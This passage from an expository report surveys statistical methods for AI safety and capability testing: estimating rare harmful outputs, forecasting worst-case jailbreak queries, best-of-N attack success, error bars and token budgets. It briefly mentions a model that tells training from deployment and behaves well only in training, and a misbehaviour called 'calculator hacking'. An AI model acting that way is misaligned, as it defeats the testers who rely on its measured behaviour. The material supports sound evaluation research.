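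Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe how importance sampling and activation extrapolation go wrong. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, because the parts it recombines aren't really independent. Their alternative breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, with one sample in ten passing each. At each step, the method drops the samples furthest from failure, then copies and varies the rest. It then multiplies the six fractions to estimate the event's probability. This often beats activation extrapolation when under- and overestimates are penalized equally. Activation extrapolation can be the better choice when underestimates are penalized much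 more heavily, as they probably should be for a catastrophic failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them.

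Brute-force sampling took more than 3 million answers per model. To need fewer, the researchers built an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

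An unsafe model may fail in different ways from the original. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if the unsafe model rarely takes a route to failure that the original does take, a few samples get enormous weights, or the estimate collapses. Longer outputs make this worse because each sample's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.01 at every token compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and agents write far more than 1,000 tokens.

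Yang and colleagues change the model's weights to make failure more common, and monitor the importance weights as they do so. On verifiable events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Their larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

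Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't use the unsafe model. They generate many answers at once with the original model, pausing at checkpoints. There, they copy partial answers that seem to be heading for failure and divide each one's weight among its copies. When too many partial answers look harmless, they drop some and transfer the weight to the others. Poor predictions of which answers will fail waste samples but don't bias the estimate. This seems the safest of these designs for a tester who doesn't know in advance what failure will look like, though it still needs a judge that can recognise failure in the finished answers.

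Outside testers often can't use these methods, which generally require access to a model's weights or internal activations. Nobody has yet shown these savings on long agent runs with the newest models, where each trial is most expensive.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly Anthropic researchers, ask how bad the worst query will be when a model receives many more queries than it did in testing. They record each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model would fail if it answered the query again, whereas a test usually records only whether the query produced a failure. A query that looks harmless in one trial can still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so these probabilities can show which queries came closest to failure even when the test produced none.

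Next they rank the queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, roughly the worst to expect among n queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that for the highest scores

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in queries then divides −ln Q(n) by the same number. Suppose the worst query in 100 fails one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 fails one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase divides it by 1.5.

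| Queries | How often the worst one fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save compute, most experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

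The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the misses were presumably very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and looked for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query would fail more often than not.

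Jones and colleagues checked the line only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They expect it to extend to larger deployments, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six orders of magnitude, and they have no data on the last three.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts at each harmful query to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with many. It fits a beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities) to the queries' chances of succeeding on a single attempt, then calculates the success rate for more attempts. With the parameters from one simulation in the paper, 0.4 and 4, an attacker succeeds on 9% of queries with one attempt, 74% with 100 and 89% with 1,000. But a few attempts aren't enough to distinguish a query that succeeds one time in 1,000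 from one that never does, so the 89% figure depends heavily on the assumed curve.

### When the tail does not continue

Forecasts like these assume that unseen failures follow the same trend as near misses. Jones and colleagues argue for this partly by analogy. Language models' average error falls along a similar curve as training grows, and drawing more queries is a bit like searching harder. They also appeal to a result from extreme value theory, that the maximum of many random quantities tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three distributions. They assume it is the Gumbel distribution. If the real tail is heavier than the Gumbel's, a forecast will be too low.

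Even if the Gumbel distribution is the right one, ten points don't determine the line precisely. If the worst of the 1,000 queries in the table had failed 1 time in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60.

A failure with a separate cause is a worse problem. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time, and only the complete phrase has any effect. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including it. If it doesn't, the scores and the forecast are the same as for a model without the flaw. With 100,000 real queries, the chance that somebody uses the phrase is 86%. Wu and Hilton raise a related case, a model that uses clues to tell whether it is in training and behaves well only there. They suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability,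 however small, but the estimation method then has to work with very small probabilities.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability that a request gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer went from about 1 in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the split was random, so nearly every request in the second group had other versions of the same request in the first, while real users will make requests that have no similar version in the test.

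Jones and colleagues do not account for changes in the kind of query, which may matter more than the shape of the tail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) starts from past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model continue them. Mismatch between the simulated and real environments was a large part of its prediction error, and the main part in the categories it predicted worst. Using the most recent conversations seemed to help. Still, an automated audit of the simulated conversations would have revealed a new misbehaviour of GPT-5.1, "calculator hacking", before release.

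Safety training doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast that was too low before may still be too low. It proposes fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits. That could help, but a developer would want to check the result with another forecasting method, since the training has optimised the model for this one.

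Before relying on a forecast, the tester can easily check the method by fitting the line to 100 of the 1,000 queries and seeing whether it predicts the worst of the other 900. If the prediction is far off, that is a good reason not to extend the line further. An accurate prediction is weaker evidence, because the phrase that appears once in 50,000 queries will usually be missing from both groups. A tester who suspects such a phrase can put it directly into the prompt. If the phrase causes a failure 90% of the time, two trials have a 99% chance of producing at least one.

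## Precision from more questions and more repeats

The 25% rule in the hacking example depends on the model's success rate, so a single success isn't enough to apply it. The developer needs to know how far the measured rate is likely to be from the rate over an unlimited number of similar exercises. Apart from systematic error, the likely size of this gap depends on how many exercises the model attempts and how many times it repeats each one.

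### The square-root law

Suppose the model attempts n independent items once each, and v is the variance of a single result. Variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes has variance n × v. The score is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². This leaves v/n, and the standard error is its square root:

standard error = √(v/n)

When each result is a pass or a fail, v = p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, v is 0.25, its highest possible value.

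| Items | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost at $10 an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | ±19.6 points | $250 |
| 100 | 5 points | ±9.8 points | $1,000 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points | $4,000 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | ±2.5 points | $16,000 |
| 6,400 | 0.63 points | ±1.2 points | $64,000 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it always takes four times as many items and costs four times as much. Going from 25 items to 100 costs $750 and lowers the standard error by 5 points, while going from 1,600 to 6,400 costs $48,000 and lowers it by about 0.6 points.

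The same law applies to differences between models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how many questions a test needs to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. With plausible made-up variances the answer is 969, so he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Detecting a 1.5-point difference would take about 3,900. (Tests that choose informative items and stop early can manage with fewer, as a later section explains.)

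### Dividing a budget between items and repeats

Miller splits the variance of a score into differences between items and randomness within an item. With n items and K trials on each,

variance of the score = (σ²_between + σ²_within/K)/n

Here σ²_between is the variance of the items' success rates, and σ²_within is the average variance of repeated results on the same item. Repeats shrink only the second term, while new items shrink both.

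In Miller's example, the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the variance between items (σ²_between) is 1/12 and the average variance within an item (σ²_within) is 1/6. Compared with one trial per item, two trials cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of trials per item can cut it by more than two thirds.

The developer originally planned 100 exercises with five trials each. The table applies Miller's variances to the same total of 500 trials, first assuming that the exercises are already available for free. The last column assumes a budget of $60,000, with each exercise costing $500 to write and each trial costing $10.

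| Trials per exercise | Standard error with 500 trials and free exercises | Standard error with $60,000 and exercises at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points (500 exercises) | 4.6 points (117 exercises) |
| 2 | 2.6 points (250 exercises) | 3.8 points (115 exercises) |
| 5 | 3.4 points (100 exercises) | 3.3 points (109 exercises) |
| 10 | 4.5 points (50 exercises) | 3.2 points (100 exercises) |
| 50 | 9.3 points (10 exercises) | 3.8 points (60 exercises) |

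If exercises are free, every repeat is wasted as long as there is an unused exercise to spend the trial on. If they cost $500, ten trials each is best, although five is nearly as good. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the formula for the best number of trials per item:

K = √((σ²_within/σ²_between) × (cost of an item/cost of a trial))

With the numbers above, this is √(2 × 50), or 10.

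Real tests can have much less randomness within items than Miller's example. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness for repeats to average out. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. The ratio σ²_within/σ²_between was about 0.28, compared with 2 in Miller's example. At that ratio, the developer's best choice falls from ten trials per exercise to about four, and repeats are worth running only if an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a trial. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, because a single run can't separate the two variances.

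Agents are probably less consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For one agent, they estimate that at least one of five attempts would succeed on 52.9% of tasks, and all five on 15.5%. That leaves about 37% of tasks with mixed results, compared with about 20% in the data from Zhou and colleagues. So repeats may improve precision more for agents, whose trials are also the most expensive.

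Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. On a true/false version of his example, each item would then always pass or always fail. The variance from a single trial per item would stay at 1/4, but all of it would now be between items, where repeats can't reduce it. For agents, temperature zero does not even remove all the randomness, as Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs. On multiple-choice tests where the model answers without reasoning first, a tester can instead score the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes the within-item variance without repeats.

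A tester who runs out of questions can vary the wording of the prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to the questions. Its plan, which adds new questions until none are left and then adds new prompt wordings, roughly halved the error. A plan that only added questions stopped reducing the error when they ran out.

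Testers can also adjust the split between items and repeats based on the results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs on the same task to bound the error, which gives narrower intervals when the runs mostly agree. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the median interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling. By the square-root law, uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

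### Comparing two models on the same items

Repeats help more when testing whether a new model is more capable than an old one. An exercise that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so if both take the same test and the tester subtracts their results item by item, much of the between-item variance cancels, but the randomness within items remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that this within-item randomness was typically the larger part of the remaining variance. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the tester treats them as coming from separate tests. Pairing the results and averaging over repeats reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

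A developer that already accepts the risk of its previous model could use this to find out fairly cheaply whether the new one is more dangerous. This would help less with the 25% rule, which depends on the new model's own success rate.

The square-root law applies to repeats too. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst single runs of the same agent on the same 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. At $10 a trial, 36 runs of 500 tasks would cost $180,000 per agent. The calculation covers only the variation between runs, so that many repeats would show which agent is better at those 500 tasks. It is less certain that the same agent would also be better at another 500.

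### Why the usual intervals fail for small tests

The 95% intervals in the first table extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. They rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this method, and it works well with thousands of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 items and found the intervals too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

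Part of the trouble is that the standard error is calculated from the same few results as the score. If a model fails all 20 exercises in a test, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the tester were certain that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every true success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of from the score. For 0 successes out of 20, both intervals run from 0 to about 16%.

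The choice of interval can affect a release decision. If the model succeeds in 2 of 20 exercises, the usual interval runs from −3% to 23%, which appears to put the model safely below the 25% threshold. The Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30%, so the success rate could be above the threshold. Calculating the Wilson interval takes one line of code and no extra trials, but it only describes the uncertainty correctly and doesn't reduce it.

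### Correlated items

All of this treats the items as independent. But ten hacking exercises that depend on the same flaw in the same web server are closer to one exercise than to ten. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the total gains an extra n(n − 1) × ρ × v. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the score = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent items would give, and that number is the effective sample size:

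effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from one model. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Items | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 909 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When a language model grades the same answer repeatedly, precision can level off almost immediately. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the model whose repeated ratings were most correlated gave as much precision as 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty gave as much as 1.123.

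The correlation is often mainly within groups, such as questions about one passage or variants of one template. With m items in each group, m replaces n in the denominator, and the ceiling applies to each group separately. Adding groups therefore still adds information when adding variants no longer does. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10. In the second case, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so going from five problems per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

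*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions per underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so the effective sample size is about 130, roughly a fortieth of the number of questions. A model that scores 75% has a confidence interval of ±7.5 points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models. Treating every question as independent would give an interval of ±1.2 points.

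The 299 trials that give a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-100 failure also have to be independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts as enough for that failure rate if they are approximately independent. If the prompts came in families of ten as similar as the GSM-Symbolic variants, all 520 would provide about as much information as 68 independent ones, which is fewer than the 299 needed.

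### Whether testers can know the correlation in advance

Even a tiny correlation between items matters if it runs through the whole test. An informal analysis from July 2026 used results from 70 models on about 1,000 items from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Its author fitted an item response theory model, which estimates each model's ability together with each item's difficulty and power to discriminate, then measured how strongly the remaining errors were correlated between items. The best estimate of this correlation, ρ, was about 0.0008. Because 1,000 items form almost 500,000 pairs, even that correlation reduces their value to that of roughly 556 independent items. Adding more items could not raise the total above the equivalent of about 1,260 independent ones.

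At that correlation, another 1,000 items would raise the effective sample size to about 770. Doubling the test would then reduce the standard error by 15%, compared with 29% if the items were independent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of items needed for a chosen effective sample size. At ρ = 0.0008, a test needs about 5,000 items to reach an effective sample size of 1,000.

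These figures are rough. The author did the project quickly at the start of a fellowship, and the formula assumes that every item is equally informative, an assumption the author calls completely false. The predicted curve still fit the data well, but other ways of estimating ρ gave ceilings of about 520 and 750.

The author tried to estimate ρ from a random 200 items, as a test's designers might before paying for the rest, but the estimate was unreliable. It was 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, and one standard deviation either way puts the ceiling anywhere from 400 to 2,000 items. Even with 800 items, the estimate was 0.0012, 50% higher than the figure from the full set.

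Correlation within known groups is easier to estimate because it is much larger. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu's pilots with 15 source questions mostly predicted the increase in error to within about 15%, whereas pilots with six were sometimes off by more than a third. But the 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it is worthwhile only if testers reuse the result. On SWE-bench Verified, public results from three earlier systems were nearly as good a guide as results from ten, but those systems had already been run on all the items.

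A developer commissioning new exercises has no such record. Suppose it plans to buy 1,000 exercises at $500 each and pauses after the first 200 to estimate ρ. If the estimate is as uncertain as it was for Omni-MATH, the remaining 800, which cost $400,000, could add the equivalent of anywhere from about 150 to about 485 independent exercises. The developer would learn the actual number only after paying for most of the exercises.

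## How much effort to allow the model on each task

Adding exercises and repeats makes a score more precise, but the score still covers only what the model can do before the tester cuts it off. Testers usually set the cut-off as a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write on each task. If an exercise takes at least 10 million tokens to solve and the budget is 2 million, the model will score zero however many times the exercise is repeated.

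The token limit on each attempt can decide whether a developer releases a model with extra safeguards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose this is the model in the hacking example, where the threshold for extra safeguards is 25%. With 2 million tokens, the developer runs 500 trials, measures a success rate of about 5% with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and releases the model without the safeguards. If the model's success rate is 30% with 50 million tokens, 100 trials at that limit have an 89% chance of giving a measured rate of at least 25%. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 each on average, so the 100 trials would cost around $1,000.

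### The capability curve

A capability curve shows how a model's score rises with the number of tokens it uses. The curve plateaus when more tokens no longer raise the score. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, draw each curve from one set of long runs. For each run on a pass-or-fail task, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at t tokens is then

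score(t) = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs)

A test with a cap of 10 million tokens also gives the score for every smaller cap. However, METR points out in a July 2026 note on ways to measure agents' capability that an agent might choose a different strategy if it knew its budget was small. The scores for smaller caps may therefore underestimate what a model can do on a small budget.

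To decide whether a curve has reached its plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

They count a curve as having plateaued if it gains less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. This is a strict standard. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, every run that succeeds only during the last doubling adds 0.2 points, so two such runs are enough for the curve to count as still rising, or one if there are only 12 tasks.

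### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without. They also used earlier AISI runs of ten models on 71 narrow cybersecurity tasks and of five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network. All of these earlier runs included feedback. Together, the new and earlier runs cover 12 different models.

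The set-up was deliberately simple. When a run got too long for the model's memory, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and a run ended early if three in a row were essentially the same. Runs with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain from the usual budget to the cap | Models still improving at the cap |
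|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | one without feedback, two with it |
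| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

The gains depend on the usual budget they are measured from. TerminalBench looks almost flat in the table because some published tests already allow 7.3 million tokens on it. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains also vary widely between models. On FrontierMath the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points, but this comes from only 12 tasks, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

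Models can also plateau for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off because it apparently could get no further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and none reached the cap of 10 million tokens. The flat curve is therefore good evidence that these models ran out of new answers in this set-up, but weak evidence about what 10 million tokens of useful work would achieve. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a better scaffold might produce gains where theirs didn't.

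The newer models improved mostly by solving tasks that earlier ones could not solve at all, and by solving tasks more consistently. They needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks where the researchers could measure this. A token cap that was large enough for the last model can therefore be too small for a new one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, although the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

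### One long run or several short ones

Some of the gains come from letting a model try again within a run. McFadyen and colleagues compared the first answer with the best one and found gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On most benchmarks, a few attempts were enough to get most of the gain, but Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Feedback also mattered most on that benchmark, where repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right and 9.3 when it didn't.

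Feedback is usually realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked. It's less realistic for an open question in medicine or biology, where there may be nobody who can confirm the answer.

A tester can also divide the same number of tokens among separate runs and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If a model solves a task 20% of the time with 1 million tokens, ten such runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. But if the task takes at least 3 million tokens, the ten short runs are all useless, and one run of 10 million might succeed. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two ways of spending the full budget in the table above:

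| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The large gain on HealthBench is consistent with its flat curve because the two use different scoring. This comparison counts an answer as a success if it scores above 0.38, the median, so ten runs give the model ten chances to succeed. A patient who received ten answers would still have to work out which was best.

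Newer models gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones. A tester who splits tokens across short runs because that worked best on older models could therefore underestimate the newest ones.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving throughout, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget eventually shrank below what independent restarts would give. The study uses that point to choose how long each run should be and how many to start.

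joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, a single attempt typically levels off, but the best result from many attempts kept improving past the point where METR researchers expected it to stop. Agents can usually see their own scores on these tasks, so they can run several attempts and keep the best. The post also reports that on PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a model, several stopped on their own after two to four hours, so the cap wasn't what limited them.

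### Longer tasks need larger budgets

A fixed token cap does the most harm on the tasks that take longest. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

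tokens needed = constant × (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A working week is only 2,400 times as long as a minute, but the rule allows it about a million times as many tokens. That is a much steeper increase than the exponent implies, so the rule is at most a very rough guide.

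The time a human needs for an individual task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation (0.32) between human difficulty ratings and agents' token use on 500 software-repair tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's trend, which covers a wider range of task lengths and counts only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task. But a tester who uses human time to set each task's token cap should leave a wide margin.

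The token cap also affects the 80% time horizon, a common measure of progress. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that frontier models have a horizon of about 2 hours on its cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the cap were the only obstacle, we would expect from the power law that a budget 20 times larger would reach tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so the models probably also fail long tasks for other reasons.

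The cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

In the March study, success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. If a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while the last takes 25 million for the same gain.

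### When more effort does not help

The main contrary evidence comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who found no improvement from a higher reasoning setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include cases where accuracy stayed the same. If the setting made no difference, chance would produce 21 or more such results about one time in five, even if none were ties. The comparisons show that more reasoning doesn't reliably help, but they are weak evidence that it generally lowers accuracy.

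Spending more money didn't reliably improve accuracy either. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and one built on GPT-5 cost $171. Hugging Face lists their accuracies as 40% and 42%. The first agent cost nine times as much, but with 300 tasks, the two-point difference in accuracy is within random error. The agents also used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison is evidence that a high bill can reflect an inefficient agent, but it doesn't show how either agent would perform with a larger budget.

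These results and AISI's can both be right, mainly because the researchers varied different things. Kapoor and colleagues varied the reasoning setting, and the higher setting allowed Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning fixed at a high setting, with up to 16,000 tokens per call to the model, and varied how long the agent could work, up to millions of tokens. An agent can think longer before each step without getting more chances to run code, see an error and fix it.

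McFadyen and colleagues also score runs differently, crediting each run with its best answer, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a test that scores only the final answer, these replacements can show up as harm from extra effort.

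Extra reasoning can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition mathematics problems, allowing between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The models were much smaller than those in AISI's study and worked without tools.

On other tasks, more effort stops helping because the model has chosen the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) followed an agent whose job was to improve another model. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On a harder set of competition problems, 14 million extra tokens led to only one more problem being solved, which could have been chance. The agent spent those tokens refining its first strategy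 and didn't find a better one.

AISI expects larger budgets to help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can in programming and hacking. Kapoor and colleagues' logs are consistent with this. Agents that checked their results with tools were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though better runs may simply include more checking. AISI's cyber results are therefore the closer comparison for the developer's hacking test. Kapoor and colleagues found one kind of extra effort unhelpful, but it would be risky to assume from this that larger budgets will stop helping on the hacking test.

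### Whose budget to assume

If the model's score keeps rising with more effort, the tester still has to decide how much effort to allow. The tester could use the budget of a typical user, the budget of a well-funded attacker, or whatever it takes for the score to level off.

In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that reporting a single score for each benchmark hides trends that matter for safety. He wants developers to report curves of performance against computing power. He also wants them to change their preparedness frameworks, the rules that link test results to safeguards, to account for realistic use of large computing budgets. McFadyen and colleagues also want curves, and explain that the high-compute end is evidence about what well-resourced attackers could do, while the low-compute end shows what everyone else could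 do.

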